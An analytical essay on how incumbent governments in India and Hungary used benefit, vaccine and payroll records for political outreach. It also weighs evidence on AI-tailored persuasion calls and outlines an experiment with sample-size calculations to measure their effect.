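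Hackenburg and Margetts's experimental design nearly excluded this possibility. They told GPT-4 to use people's traits to choose its arguments but never to mention them, so that nobody would notice the tailoring. A party with benefit records might instead begin its message by mentioning the missing form. No one has tested whether this would win her vote or only her thanks for the help.

Mistakes in the records could cancel the gain. In the American experiment, messages tailored to the wrong traits were about 3.1 points less persuasive than generic ones. If a correct record adds 0.43 points and a wrong one subtracts 3.1, tailoring makes messages less persuasive on average once more than about 12% of the records are wrong. This estimate is rough because it combines results from conversations in Britain and written messages in the United States. In a conversation, the pensioner can correct a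 mistake, but she may also stop trusting the caller who made it.

Accurate details could also put a pensioner off if she wonders how the party got them. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which ads became much less effective when people learned that advertisers had used data about them without consent. But *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that ads tailored to personality kept their advantage when shown with pop-up warnings. Such a warning is fairly abstract, whereas a pensioner who hears the date of her last payment knows that someone has opened her file. The persuasive campaigns that people disliked in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey also adapted their arguments to what each person said, so the tailoring itself may have put some people off.

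### Who calls, and when

*Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) found little research on political targeting, and the experiments above are mainly about the content of messages. The records may be more useful to an incumbent for reaching voters than for tailoring messages to them. In the earlier example, more accurate phone numbers alone would bring 25,000 extra votes, about 29 times the 860 from tailoring the conversations.

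Advertisers can also use personal data to choose who sees a message without changing the message itself. A University of Wisconsin team asked more than 10,000 people to install an app that recorded every ad they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 American election. According to the university's magazine, On Wisconsin, those who saw Facebook ads that discouraged voting were 1.9% less likely to vote than those who didn't. The advertisers may have picked people who were already less likely to vote, so the ads may not have caused the whole difference. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* points out that studies that report only average effects can miss effects on the groups that campaigns target.

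A government also knows when a benefit is on a recipient's mind. It could call the pensioner on the morning her grant arrives, while a challenger would have to guess the date. She might feel more grateful that day than three months later, but she might also forget the call before the election. The experiments above didn't test such timing.

The experiments also did not test a call from a ministry. A pensioner is more likely to answer a call from the pension office than one from a political party, and to stay on the line, because she may lose money if she ignores the office. She may also consider an official less partisan than a campaigner, which could matter because ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it politically biased. But praise for the ruling party from her pension office could seem improper to her, or frighten her. If she votes for the party out of fear, the call has worked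 as a threat, but an experiment that recorded only her vote would count it as persuasion.

### An experiment that could separate these effects

Researchers could test these possibilities by having the same AI system make the same kind of call to people who receive a benefit. They would randomly vary whether the AI has no personal data, data that any campaign can buy, or the person's true benefit history, and whether it says it is calling for a party or a ministry. A control group would get no call.

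The difference between benefit history and commercial data matters most, because a challenger can buy commercial data. If both kinds of data raised support by two points, benefit records would give the incumbent no advantage in the conversation itself. If benefit history helped only when the ministry called, a party with a leaked copy of the records would gain little unless it could also speak for the state.

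All groups would need phone numbers of the same quality, or the researchers could not tell better arguments from better reach. They could test reach separately by varying the opening line, for example between a general greeting and a mention of the late grant. They would need only about 8,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share who talk.

Effects on voting are much harder to detect. For a difference of d between two groups, with turnout near 50% and the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), each group needs about

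n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25/d² people.

For a difference of one percentage point, d is 0.01 and n is about 39,000. But if only 2% of those called hold a conversation, a one-point effect on them averages 0.02 points across the whole group, and n rises to 98 million. The researchers should therefore wait until someone has started talking before a computer randomly chooses which data the AI can see. Each group would then need about 39,000 conversations, or roughly two million calls. Detecting an effect of 0.43 points would take about 212,000 conversations per group. Using records of who voted in past elections could reduce these numbers.

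Turnout is the easiest outcome to check, because many places record who voted. For vote choice, the researchers would have to use surveys or compare precincts. Measuring behaviour as well as opinions is still worthwhile. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but notes that in other fields, effects on attitudes don't always match effects on behaviour.

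No ministry should campaign for the ruling party for the sake of an experiment. Instead, volunteers could download their own benefit history and agree to share it, and the ministry could put its name on a neutral call reminding people to vote. But volunteers would know how the AI got their data, so the experiment couldn't show how people react when a stranger unexpectedly mentions their late grant. Even a neutral reminder could help the ruling party if most people who receive the benefit support it, so the researchers would have to make few calls or include people likely to vote for other parties.

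## How Indian governments and parties have used beneficiary records

In the weeks before India's 2024 general election, the national government contacted hundreds of millions of people by phone and WhatsApp, partly using contact details from its own benefit records. The outreach had no control group, so nobody can say how many votes it won or lost. In several states, parties have used similar records with human callers and canvassers. Many of the accusations about this come from rival parties, from police who answered to a rival government, or from party workers who wouldn't give their names.

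### The national government's outreach in 2024

The government called the outreach Viksit Bharat Sampark, roughly "Developed India Contact". Officials gave few details until someone filed a freedom-of-information request. They first replied that the outreach had begun on 15 March 2024 and that the IT ministry had spent nothing on it "so far". After the applicant appealed, MyGov, the government's platform for consulting citizens, replied that the outreach had begun on 14 February and that MyGov had allocated about 190 million rupees ($2.3 million) for it. The Internet Freedom Foundation analysed this second reply in May 2026.

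The official purpose was to collect feedback on six schemes, which provide income support for farmers, loans for street vendors, health insurance, cooking gas, and rural and urban housing. The contact details came from the schemes' beneficiary databases and the telecom regulator's database of mobile subscribers. By 17 March, the outreach had contacted about 3.9 million people through manual calls, 64.5 million through AI bot calls and 419.9 million through WhatsApp chatbots. If nobody was counted twice, the allocation comes to about 0.4 rupees per person, or half a US cent. The true cost may have been higher, because BSNL, the state telephone company that ran the outreach, could have absorbed some of it.

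These figures don't show how many people the government identified through benefit records. MyGov did not say which database it used for which channel, and the subscriber database also covers people who receive no benefits. Kodali noted in The Wire that foreigners living in the United Arab Emirates had received the WhatsApp message, which suggests that at least part of the list was crudely compiled.

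The disclosure also contains no evidence of generative AI or of arguments tailored to individuals. An "AI bot call" could be a recorded script that recognises a few spoken answers, and a WhatsApp chatbot may only offer a fixed menu. The part of the outreach that became public was a standard letter from Prime Minister Modi. According to The CSR Journal, it covered housing and health schemes, but also a new sales tax, the end of Kashmir's special constitutional status and action against terrorism. The last three topics were unnecessary for a survey about cooking gas or housing grants.

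The best evidence against the official purpose is that MyGov, when asked, had no information on how many suggestions people had sent or which ministries had received them. Poor record-keeping could explain this, but a government that contacts 488 million people for their opinions would normally count the replies.

The timing was also disputed. India's Model Code of Conduct, which restricts government publicity during elections, took effect on 16 March. The Trinamool Congress, an opposition party, complained that voters had received the letter that day and that it praised the government at public expense. The ministry replied that it had sent the messages on 15 March and that network limits might have delayed some. On 21 March the Election Commission of India (2024) told the ministry that people were still complaining of new deliveries and ordered it to stop them. The Commission confirmed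 that the code now applied to the messages, but did not say that the ministry had broken it by sending them.

Modi stayed in office after the election, but his party, the BJP, lost its parliamentary majority. Al Jazeera reported that economists blamed rural distress and a weak job market. The party might have done worse without the outreach, or the letter might have annoyed as many people as it won over.

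The BJP was also contacting beneficiaries itself. Telangana Today's *BJP tapping Central scheme beneficiaries for LS polls* (2024) reports that the party was gathering names and phone numbers of people on national schemes in Telangana, a southern state. Party sources said that each local worker would look after 20 families and report back until polling day, aiming to win more than 80% of beneficiaries' votes. The sources did not say where the lists came from, and workers could have compiled them by knocking on doors. According to a list of cases in The Wire, the BJP's Amit Shah had asked volunteers before the 2019 election to contact more than 220 million families that had benefited from government schemes. At 20 families each, this would take 11 million workers, which helps explain the appeal of automated calls.

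### The Seva Mitra app in Andhra Pradesh

Two rival parties have governed Andhra Pradesh, another southern state, since 2014, and each has been accused of using government data against the other. In 2019, when the Telugu Desam Party (TDP) was in power, its workers used an app called Seva Mitra, built by the company IT Grids. Workers of the opposition YSR Congress Party (YSRCP) found that the app recorded families' caste and asked whom they were likely to vote for. After the YSRCP complained, police in neighbouring Telangana raided the company's offices in Hyderabad.

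A state forensic laboratory found 78,221,397 Aadhaar records from the two states in the seized material, according to Article 14's *Govt Has Cleared Linking Of Aadhaar & Voter Data* (2021). The Influence Industry Project reports that the data also included voter numbers, photographs and the welfare schemes open to each person.

If a pension list and the electoral roll both include Aadhaar numbers, a computer can match "S. Lakshmi" on one with "Lakshmi Devi S." on the other without relying on their names. A party without government files can buy phone numbers and caste data on the black market, but the privacy researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan told Article 14 that this data is poor and that correcting it through surveys takes party workers enormous effort.

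The laboratory's finding shows that IT Grids had the records. The police suspected that the data was stolen and that the TDP used it to target voters and remove opponents from the electoral roll. Andhra Pradesh did delete about 2.5 million names around that election after officials linked voter cards to Aadhaar, but the app's role in those deletions is still only suspected.

The origin of the records is also unclear. The agency that runs Aadhaar filed a police complaint in April 2019 saying that someone could have taken them from its central server or from state data hubs, which held copies made by state governments. It later said that nobody had breached its servers and that IT Grids might have collected the numbers directly from individuals. Collecting 78 million numbers this way would have been very difficult for an app developer.

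The TDP denied wrongdoing and said that the app used public information. It also accused Telangana's government, which another party led, of stealing TDP data to help the YSRCP. The TDP had some reason to object, because the police who investigated the case answered to that government. However, the national government's Aadhaar agency also treated the records as illegally obtained. The investigation was still open at the end of 2023. The TDP lost the 2019 election to the YSRCP.

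### The YSRCP's volunteers

Within a month of taking office, the YSRCP government began appointing "volunteers" to deliver pensions and other services to people's doors. It paid each of them 5,000 rupees ($60) a month to look after 50 households and ordered them to serve everyone regardless of political affiliation.

Al Jazeera's *An Indian state used citizens’ data on political beliefs to deny benefits*, the main investigation of the scheme, reports that about 260,000 volunteers covered more than 1.3 million households, which would be only five each. South First's *Volunteers, secretariat, gruha saradhis* (2023) cites the state's website, which listed 255,713 volunteers in December 2023. At 50 households each, they covered about 12.8 million, so Al Jazeera's household figure is almost certainly too low by a factor of ten.

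The volunteers' pay came to about 15 billion rupees a year, or 1,200 rupees per household. That is about 3,000 times what the national government allocated per person contacted in 2024, though a volunteer who brings a pension every month does far more than a WhatsApp message. A party that relies on brokers usually has to pay them itself, but here the state paid people who could do a broker's work. Local officials chose the volunteers by interview, but several party workers told Al Jazeera that only people whom YSRCP leaders recommended got the job.

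Volunteers surveyed each household through a mobile app. Kodali analysed the app's source code, and the Al Jazeera reporter checked his analysis. The app had fields for address, job, caste, religion, education and health, including diseases and pregnancies. According to South First, volunteers also recorded Aadhaar and phone numbers and checked the details every six months. Article 14's *Andhra Govt Helps Itself To Citizens’ Data To Design Policy* describes a man collecting data door to door in the town of Srikakulam, where he photographs residents, takes every adult's fingerprints and logs each home's location.

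The government also asked volunteers to note people's "felt needs" and their feedback on its performance. A volunteer who hears every month what a family thinks of the government can guess how they vote. Bhaskar Basava, a local journalist, told Al Jazeera that YSRCP committees at each polling station sorted voters into supporters, opponents and neutrals with the volunteers' help, and colour-coded the voter lists accordingly.

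After election officials restricted the volunteers' role in campaigns, the YSRCP appointed about 520,000 party workers called *gruha saradhis* ("house charioteers"), two or three for every 50 households. The volunteers introduced them to families as people who could solve problems with benefits, and a party source told South First that some were volunteers' relatives. The party could learn what a volunteer knew through these workers, without anyone copying a database.

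Al Jazeera also found social media posts showing YSRCP leaders handing out leaflets addressed to the head of each family. The leaflets listed the benefits the family had received over the years and asked for its vote. The party's own leaflets are strong evidence that it had individual payment records. They are also a clear case of personalised credit claiming, which the party could do with only a database and a printer. But they may have won few votes, because a family that got its pension from a government volunteer every month probably already knew whom to thank.

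In reply to an information request, the state government said it kept the data in its own data centre and shared it only with departments that had signed access forms. Raminfo, the company that trained the volunteers, denied building their software. I-PAC, the YSRCP's campaign consultancy, said it neither had nor used voter data. Some of its former staff had coordinated the volunteers. The YSRCP leader's office didn't answer Al Jazeera's questions.

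### Benefits that stopped in Garapadu

In early 2021, about 50 residents of Garapadu village told their council leader, Meda Ramana, that their benefits had suddenly stopped. They had been receiving between 10,000 and 120,000 rupees a year ($119 to $1,430). Staff at the village office told Ramana that these people had "migrated", although they still lived in the village. Ramana's husband, a TDP worker, went through the list of their names and said every family supported his party.

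In April 2022, 27 of the women sued. The state's high court found them eligible, reprimanded the government for the volunteers' "illegal actions" and had the women's benefits restored. Al Jazeera does not report any ruling on the women's claim of a political motive. Their lawyer said that residents of other villages filed more than 100 similar complaints that year.

The evidence of a political motive comes from an anonymous former volunteer in Garapadu. He said local YSRCP leaders saw the survey data before the welfare officials did and told volunteers to remove TDP supporters and neutral villagers from the lists. The volunteers then told these people to join the YSRCP if they wanted their benefits back.

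If this is right, the party tied benefits to membership, which it could check, rather than to votes. A woman could join, recover her money and still vote for the TDP. The threat might have made her more determined to vote for it.

Garapadu had 13 volunteers and so about 650 households. If each of the 50 complaints came from a different household, roughly one household in 13 had lost benefits. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the state, so it is unclear whether Garapadu was typical. The volunteers probably did not need the app to find TDP supporters, because neighbours in a village of that size generally know each other's politics. The app might have been more useful in cities, or for giving officials a plausible reason to stop a payment.

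Errors could explain some exclusions. Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which combines records from many sources, to determine who qualifies for benefits. Amnesty International (2024) cites an Al Jazeera investigation which found that people had lost benefits after the system wrongly linked them to assets such as cars. People could also lose benefits if they were wrongly recorded as having migrated. To show that politics decided who lost benefits in Andhra Pradesh, investigators would have to compare the error rate among TDP supporters with the rate among similar YSRCP supporters.

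In March 2024 the Election Commission filed criminal cases against volunteers who had campaigned for the YSRCP. Ten days later it barred all volunteers from their duties, including paying out benefits. The YSRCP lost the state election to the TDP that May. The volunteers had worked with the households for almost five years, but the party lost their official help in the last weeks of the campaign, so its defeat is imperfect evidence of what the whole system could do.

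N. Ramesh Kumar, a former state election commissioner, called it "far bigger than Cambridge Analytica", the consultancy that used Facebook data in American and British campaigns. He was already a party to the dispute, because in 2021 he had ordered the volunteers to stay out of local election campaigns and hand in their official phones. His comparison is fair in terms of the number of households and the detail of the data, but nobody has measured how many votes changed.

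### Free phones in Chhattisgarh

In 2018 the BJP government of Chhattisgarh, in central India, gave smartphones to 2.9 million people, mostly one woman in each household. The phones showed Chief Minister Raman Singh's face on the home screen and came with a campaign app for him and another for Modi. Gulf News' *Free mobile phones for voters in Chattisgarh*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes the run-up to the state election.

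About 350 contractors called the recipients from a government-owned building. The state had hired them, but the BJP was now paying them. They asked whether people were happy with the phone and other government programmes, then whether they would vote and for whom. A party worker said that the BJP sent activists to visit those who planned to abstain or to vote for its rival, the Indian National Congress. When Chain Sahu, a school cook, complained about her pay, her caller promised to take her concerns to Singh and urged her to vote for the BJP.

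Callers, recipients and a party insider all described the calls. The state's chief electoral officer considered them legal as long as the party paid, but he told the agency that held the list of recipients not to share it. The national Election Commission was examining whether the BJP had obtained the list improperly. Congress argued that every party should get the list if one did, while a BJP vice-president said there was nothing wrong with urging people to vote. The agency said it had not shared the data with anyone. Its denial and the callers' accounts could both be true if the contractors had kept the list from their earlier work for the state.

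If each of the 350 callers completed 60 calls a day, they would need 138 days to reach all 2.9 million people. In 2024 the national government's AI bot calls reached an average of about 2 million people a day. AI voice calls cost about an eighth as much as calls from call centres, according to an estimate in Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*. But Sahu's caller could respond to a complaint about her pay, and there is no evidence that the 2024 system could do that.

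Singh lost office after 15 years despite the phones, and ThePrint reported in December 2018 that a Congress-led government had taken over. About a dozen recipients had told the New York Times reporters that they hardly used their phones because of poor batteries, crashing apps and small data allowances. Disappointing gifts that carry a leader's face may do him more harm than good.

### Text messages in Puducherry and calls in Karnataka

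Before the 2021 election in Puducherry, a small territory on the south-eastern coast, the BJP texted voters inviting them to join WhatsApp groups for their polling stations. A. Anand, an activist, told the Madras High Court that people with two phones got the text only on the number they had linked to Aadhaar. People who had recently moved were invited to the group for their new address.

The BJP, which governed nationally, denied using non-public data. It said its workers had collected the numbers in a field survey but gave the police no evidence of the survey. The court called Anand's allegation "credible", thought it unlikely that so many residents had given canvassers their details, and ordered the Election Commission and the Aadhaar agency to investigate. By December 2021 the case had not returned to court, so the source of the numbers remained unproved. The BJP's alliance won the election.

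The evidence from Karnataka is weaker. During the 2024 national campaign, residents of Bangalore South told Deccan Herald that callers for the Congress candidate, Sowmya Reddy, knew which state benefits they received. Congress governed Karnataka and had introduced five welfare schemes the year before. A student said a caller had "confirmed" that he got free electricity and then asked for his vote in return for more such schemes. But so many households in Karnataka get free electricity that the caller could have guessed. Another resident said her caller had asked whether she received any benefits and, when she said no, offered to help her apply.

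That second call suggests that some callers had no benefit file to consult. A Congress representative denied the allegations, suggested that the opposition might have invented them, and promised to act on any formal complaint. Reddy lost to the BJP. A caller needs no government data to offer help with an application, so a challenger can make the same offer.

### Telangana's use of voter data

In Telangana, data moved from the electoral roll to the pension system. In 2015 the Election Commission approved a project to link voter cards with Aadhaar, and officials ran it on the state government's data hub rather than on the commission's own servers. The Supreme Court stopped the linking that year, but the state kept the data.

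Between March 2019 and July 2021, Telangana used the names, voter numbers and photographs of 216,488 voters to check that pensioners were alive. Pensioners uploaded selfies, and software compared them with their voter photographs. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, obtained a letter in which the state's chief electoral officer confirmed this. He wrote that his office had not known about this use.

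A software company's invoice mentions connecting the pension system to the voter data. One of the company's executives said that the government had approved all the data and that the company had no access to it. Another said that, as far as he knew, the system didn't use voter data, but the electoral officer's letter contradicts this.

Nobody has shown that a party campaigned with this data, and checking that pensioners are alive is a normal task for a pension office. But the government had joined the electoral roll to a benefit file, which is the hardest step in building a list of voters on benefits. In 2020 it also tested the same face-matching at ten polling stations. A pensioner who is identified by her face both to collect her pension and to vote might well wonder whether the government can link her pension to her ballot, even if it never does.

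### AI and benefit records in the 2026 state elections

In February 2026, two months before Kerala's state election, government employees received WhatsApp messages with a photograph of the chief minister, Pinarayi Vijayan. The Kerala High Court (2026) said the messages addressed each person by name and told them that their cost-of-living allowance would rise, and when. According to Republic World (2026), the petitioners alleged that the messages went to nearly 500,000 employees, judges and benefit recipients and were part of Vijayan's campaign.

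The judge first ordered the messages to stop and questioned how the chief minister's office had got the numbers, but he dismissed the case in March. Onmanorama (2026) reported that he found the account belonged to the Kerala State IT Mission, the agency that stores the state's payroll data, and that the agency had used this data to send the messages. According to Verdictum's *Measure Of Good Governance In Social Welfare State, Not Privacy Violation* (2026), he also held that telling employees about their pay through an official channel was neither illegitimate nor political.

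The court established which records the sender had used and rejected the claim of political misuse. The photograph still looks like an attempt to claim credit, as did the prime minister's signature in the pension text discussed earlier. The records covered state employees rather than people on benefits, and a simple mail merge could have produced the messages.

Reports on AI in the 2026 campaigns mostly describe material for a wide audience. NDTV reported that the BJP planned to use generative AI for short videos and animated stories mocking opposition leaders, each with a disclaimer. The Quint found about 19 unlabelled AI-generated videos from four state campaigns between January and April. Some contained welfare messages, and official accounts of the BJP, Congress and Tamil Nadu's ruling DMK shared several of the 19. None of these reports describes an AI system that used a person's benefit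 records to talk with them about their vote. Such use could have gone unreported, because private calls and chats are much harder for journalists to find than public videos, and MyGov's figures for 2024 took two years to come out.

Three of the five governments that faced voters lost on 4 May 2026, Rizwan reports in *Assembly Polls 2026* (2026). Congress replaced Vijayan's Left government in Kerala, the film star Vijay's new party defeated the DMK in Tamil Nadu, and the BJP took West Bengal from the Trinamool Congress. The governments of Assam and Puducherry, each led by the BJP or allied with it, survived. In 2024, the Trinamool had posted a screenshot that showed personal details of people on state schemes, according to The Wire.

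We can learn little from these results about the value of benefit records, partly because the Election Commission had been removing large numbers of names from the electoral roll since July 2025. The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026) quotes a 40-year-old man named Faridul who had voted 15 times and was in trouble because the roll listed him as "Fa. Ridul". An AI system that can't match two spellings of a name can prevent someone from voting, which can affect an election without persuading anybody. The Supreme Court criticised the exercise for its arbitrary conditions and opaque AI software.

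By mid-April, about 3.4 million people in West Bengal had appealed against their removal from the electoral roll, but local activists could document only about 2,300 decisions by the end of the month, according to The Reporters' Collective. On 4 June, a month after the change of government, the state's food department announced a twelve-day check of its lists of people who receive subsidised grain, based on the results of the voter-roll revision. Anyone the software had wrongly removed from the roll could therefore also lose their food ration.

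## Hungary's use of public-service data in 2022 and 2026

In 2022 and 2026, Hungary's government sent political messages to people who had given it their contact details for other reasons, mainly to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The ruling party, Fidesz, won the 2022 election easily but lost badly in 2026. It had governed since 2010 under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, with a small Christian Democratic ally. Its appointees dominated several of the bodies that ruled on complaints about the messages.

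The main account of the 2022 campaign is Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022). The organisation interviewed legal experts, journalists, campaign consultants, five political parties and nine voters who said campaigns had misused their data. It also read government emails and letters, court rulings and decisions of the data protection authority, and tested the parties' websites for trackers. It had no access to the parties' voter databases, so it couldn't check what they contained.

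A Hungarian civil rights organisation helped find some of the nine voters, and Human Rights Watch does not treat them as representative. It also says it did not assess whether data-driven campaigning works, and does not imply that the misuse of data decided the election.

### From vaccine notices to campaign messages

The government opened its vaccine registration website on 7 December 2020. People entered an email address, a phone number and other details, and could tick a box allowing the government to contact them later. One woman remembered hearing at first that only people who registered would get the vaccine. Another told Human Rights Watch that ticking the box "was not a free choice".

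In 2021 the government used the list mostly for health notices. Of the 16 emails from that year that Human Rights Watch reviewed, 14 were about vaccination, one announced a government survey on life after the pandemic and one was political. On 8 January 2022, three months before the election, recipients got an email about a higher minimum wage, tax cuts and new support for pensioners, young people and families. A government may reasonably announce such changes, but they were unrelated to the pandemic. From then until June, only one of the emails that Human Rights Watch reviewed was about vaccination.

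The email of 24 February, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attacked the opposition directly by claiming it wanted to send Hungarian soldiers and weapons to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch considers this claim a misrepresentation. On 28 March another email asked people to back the government in an anti-LGBT referendum held on the same day as the election.

The list covered about 6.5 million voters, and Hungary had 8.1 million eligible voters in 2026. Human Rights Watch does not describe any tailoring of the emails to individuals, so the government mainly gained reach from the list. A lawyer whom the study calls Zsofia had blocked the government's direct mail for years, but the January email still reached her because she had registered for a vaccine. The email angered her and others among the nine.

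### Letters to parents and farmers

In early February 2022 the tax authority posted a letter signed by Orbán to people who had applied for a tax benefit for families with children. In it, he recalled cuts to family benefits under Ferenc Gyurcsány, a former prime minister whose party belonged to the opposition alliance. He also declared that "Hungary is moving forward, not backward!", which was close to a Fidesz slogan. A government decree had ordered the tax authority to tell parents about refunds and reliefs, so it had a legitimate reason to write to them but not to include the political passages.

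This letter is the clearest Hungarian example of microtargeting with beneficiary records, because the government chose the recipients by the benefit they had claimed. The letter also implied that they could lose the benefit under the opposition. Going by Baumgartner's findings on Brazil, this warning was probably more effective than claiming credit for the benefit.

On 1 April, two days before the election, the Chamber of Agriculture emailed its members a letter from Orbán about the war and the need to preserve shared achievements. A man with a small food business told Human Rights Watch that he had given the chamber his details because he was required to be a member. The study also mentions reports that the State Treasury, which administers pensions, had sent out pro-government material.

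### The party's own list

The government and the chamber sent these messages themselves, so Fidesz did not need to see anyone's address. The party had its own database, the Kubatov list, to identify its supporters. The list was named after the party director, Gábor Kubatov.

According to Hungarian media, activists go door to door and give each voter a code, such as T for a supporter, E for an opponent and B for someone undecided. Other codes record that a person has moved or died. A Fidesz training video from 2009, which a whistleblower released in 2012, explained how campaigns used the list. In 2018 a local party leader posted a video showing an online version of the list with names and phone numbers. A government official told the investigative outlet Direkt36 that in 2022 activists would use tablets to see which doors they still had to knock on. Fidesz says the list is a legal register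 of sympathisers.

Nobody has shown that Fidesz added government data to this list. One voter living abroad got a recorded call from Orbán on a Hungarian number she remembered giving only to the vaccine website. Another got recorded calls from three numbers registered to Fidesz, which later told him it held no data on him. These accounts are suggestive, but people forget where they have given their phone number, and automated systems can dial numbers at random. Several experts also suspected that Fidesz updated the list with answers to "national consultations", questionnaires the government sends to citizens. Human Rights Watch could not verify this.

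### How the authorities handled complaints

In a reply dated 1 December 2022, the day the study came out, the government denied misusing personal data. It argued that people had agreed to further contact when they signed up for a newsletter on the vaccine website.

The data protection authority, whose head the prime minister selects, had already accepted this argument on 2 April, the day before the election. The website had asked people to consent to "subsequent contact" without limiting the subject, so the authority concluded that the government could write to them about anything. Human Rights Watch objected that this reasoning defeats purpose limitation, since a government could avoid the rule by describing its purpose vaguely.

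The authority received three complaints about the government's letter on tax refunds. It closed two because the complainants did not answer its questions, and found no breach in the third. It found that the Chamber of Agriculture had broken the law, but issued only a warning. After an investigation of the Kubatov list in 2020, its recommendations to Fidesz included printing a privacy notice in larger type. A lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) said the authority had avoided the main issue, which was whether the party could record voters' political allegiances at all.

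Human Rights Watch accuses the authority of examining the opposition more closely than Fidesz. This is hard to judge because the authority received 250 complaints about texts and calls supporting opposition parties, but only two about calls from Fidesz and an unspecified number about its texts. Even an impartial authority would probably have opened more cases against the opposition. Some of the complaints against the opposition were justified. The National Election Commission ruled that a recorded call from the wife of the opposition's candidate for prime minister had gone to voters without the explicit consent the law requires.

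The commission treated the email of 24 February as government information, not campaigning. On 5 March the Supreme Court disagreed and found that the email had violated equal opportunity between the parties. Six days later the Constitutional Court annulled that ruling because the email "served a public interest purpose" during a war in a neighbouring country.

In the case about the referendum email, the Supreme Court reasoned that rival campaigns could reach the same people through other channels. But even the united opposition had no comparable list. About 800,000 people took part in its 2021 primary election, and roughly a third of them, about 270,000, gave their contact details. The vaccine list was about 24 times as large. The opposition also gathered contacts through petitions, but these are unlikely to have closed the gap.

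A final judgment on the use of the data came only in August 2026, after Fidesz had lost power. The HCLU had sued on behalf of a client who had received political emails. According to Népszava's *Megvan a jogerős ítélet* (2026), the Budapest Court of Appeal held that people on the vaccine website had consented only to messages about vaccination and the epidemic, so all other messages were unlawful. The data protection authority had concluded the opposite, and the government had already used the list in two national elections.

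### The same methods in 2026

The government emailed people on the vaccine list again in March 2026, this time warning of danger from Ukraine. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, documented this in a joint report with five other organisations, including the HCLU. The government also sent political messages through the online portal for public services, and the state electricity company sent households letters with Orbán's portrait. A 2018 amendment had exempted government communication from the campaign rules, which made such messages hard to challenge.

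International observers confirmed the general pattern. A mission led by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), found in its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that the government had used the data of people registered for government programmes to send messages on security that largely echoed the ruling party's. By 9 April, three days before the vote, the data protection authority had received 34 complaints about campaign messages from government bodies, and the election commission had received nine.

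The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of messages. If the government emailed 6.5 million people, 34 complaints would be about one per 190,000 recipients. People who remembered how the authorities had handled complaints in 2022 may also have thought it pointless to complain again. ODIHR did not name the programmes or estimate how many people received the messages.

The observers also heard credible reports of pressure on voters in nine counties, particularly Roma, through public employment schemes, social services and vote buying. Separately, the HCLU received reports of roughly 150 people, mostly Roma, being added to the register of minority voters without their consent. Voters on this register can choose only their minority's list, not a party's, and many of those affected found out at the polling station that they were on it. Some reports linked the entries to personal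 details collected when people received free food. If these reports are right, some people lost their vote for a party list because they had accepted food, without anyone persuading or threatening them.

### AI videos for everyone

AI was much more visible in 2026 than in 2022, mainly in videos. Fidesz published one on its official Facebook page in which a young girl asks about her father, who is then executed, apparently in Ukraine. Another, on Orbán's page, shows the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, taking a late-night call from the president of the European Commission. Both posts labelled the video as AI-generated. The election commission received 62 complaints about social media content, 14 of them about a single AI video.

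These videos were broadcast propaganda rather than personalised persuasion, because everyone who opened one saw the same film. Facebook's algorithms influenced who saw them, but neither ODIHR nor Political Capital describes anyone using government records to choose the audience.

Until 2025, a party could upload a list of email addresses to Facebook and buy advertisements aimed at those people. Two members of the 2022 opposition alliance told Human Rights Watch they had used this tool. In 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped accepting political advertising in the European Union because of new EU rules. Some Fidesz candidates got around the ban, but the party relied mainly on ordinary posts.

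Some opposition candidates in Hungary's 2022 election used a Facebook chatbot from Datadat, a campaign technology company. It was the closest thing to an AI conversation that Human Rights Watch found in that campaign. The news site 24.hu reported that the chatbot recorded people's views on political issues so that campaigns could target messages to them more precisely. Datadat declined to comment. The evidence from the 2022 and 2026 elections includes no conversational AI system that used government records, so it doesn't show what such a system could do.

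### Why Fidesz lost

On 12 April 2026 Magyar's party, TISZA, won 53.2% of the list vote and Fidesz 38.6%. Turnout was almost 80%, a record. TISZA won 141 of the 199 seats, Fidesz fell from 135 seats in 2022 to 52, and Orbán conceded.

Political Capital and its partners attribute much of the defeat to the economy. Most voters had felt their living standards falling since autumn 2022, while prices rose quickly and hospitals, schools and transport deteriorated. The report also argues that voters now had a convincing alternative. Magyar's movement emerged in spring 2024, after a scandal over a government pardon, and most smaller opposition parties later stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. Discontent had lasted for more than a year before Magyar appeared, so voters probably needed a credible party as well as economic grievances to change the government.

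In-person campaigning also seems to have mattered. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an analysis by a pro-democracy group, Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and TISZA had over 2,500 local groups. TISZA's supporters did not need a government list to talk to their neighbours. Political Capital judges that this direct contact was more powerful than the government's information apparatus.

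Fidesz was also losing the competition for attention online. Monitoring of nearly 900 social media accounts found that its politicians posted two to three times as much as TISZA's but got half as many interactions. The most popular posts were usually light-hearted and personal. *Breaking the Spell* concludes that Orbán's AI offensive failed to persuade voters, but it could not measure how many people would have voted differently without the videos. Interactions don't measure persuasion either, since someone may watch a frightening video and change her vote without reacting to it online.

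### What the defeat can show about the data

Fidesz's defeat in 2026 shows that a ruling party can lose heavily despite having government contact lists, a friendly public broadcaster, state advertising and no limit on campaign spending, but not that the lists were worthless. Fidesz might have won only 37% of the vote without its emails, or as much as 40% if the emails had annoyed fewer people. Its 2022 victory doesn't show how much the lists mattered either, because the party had most of the same advantages then and faced a weaker opposition. Since the government used the vaccine list in both elections, having the list can't explain why the results differed so much.

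TISZA won about 928,000 more list votes than Fidesz, so Fidesz would have had to win over about 464,000 TISZA voters to draw level, or about 7% of the 6.5 million people on the vaccine list. In the most favourable of the earlier hypothetical cases, AI conversations won votes equal to 1.8% of everyone on the list, or 117,000 votes here. Even if all of those votes came from TISZA, they would have closed only a quarter of the gap.

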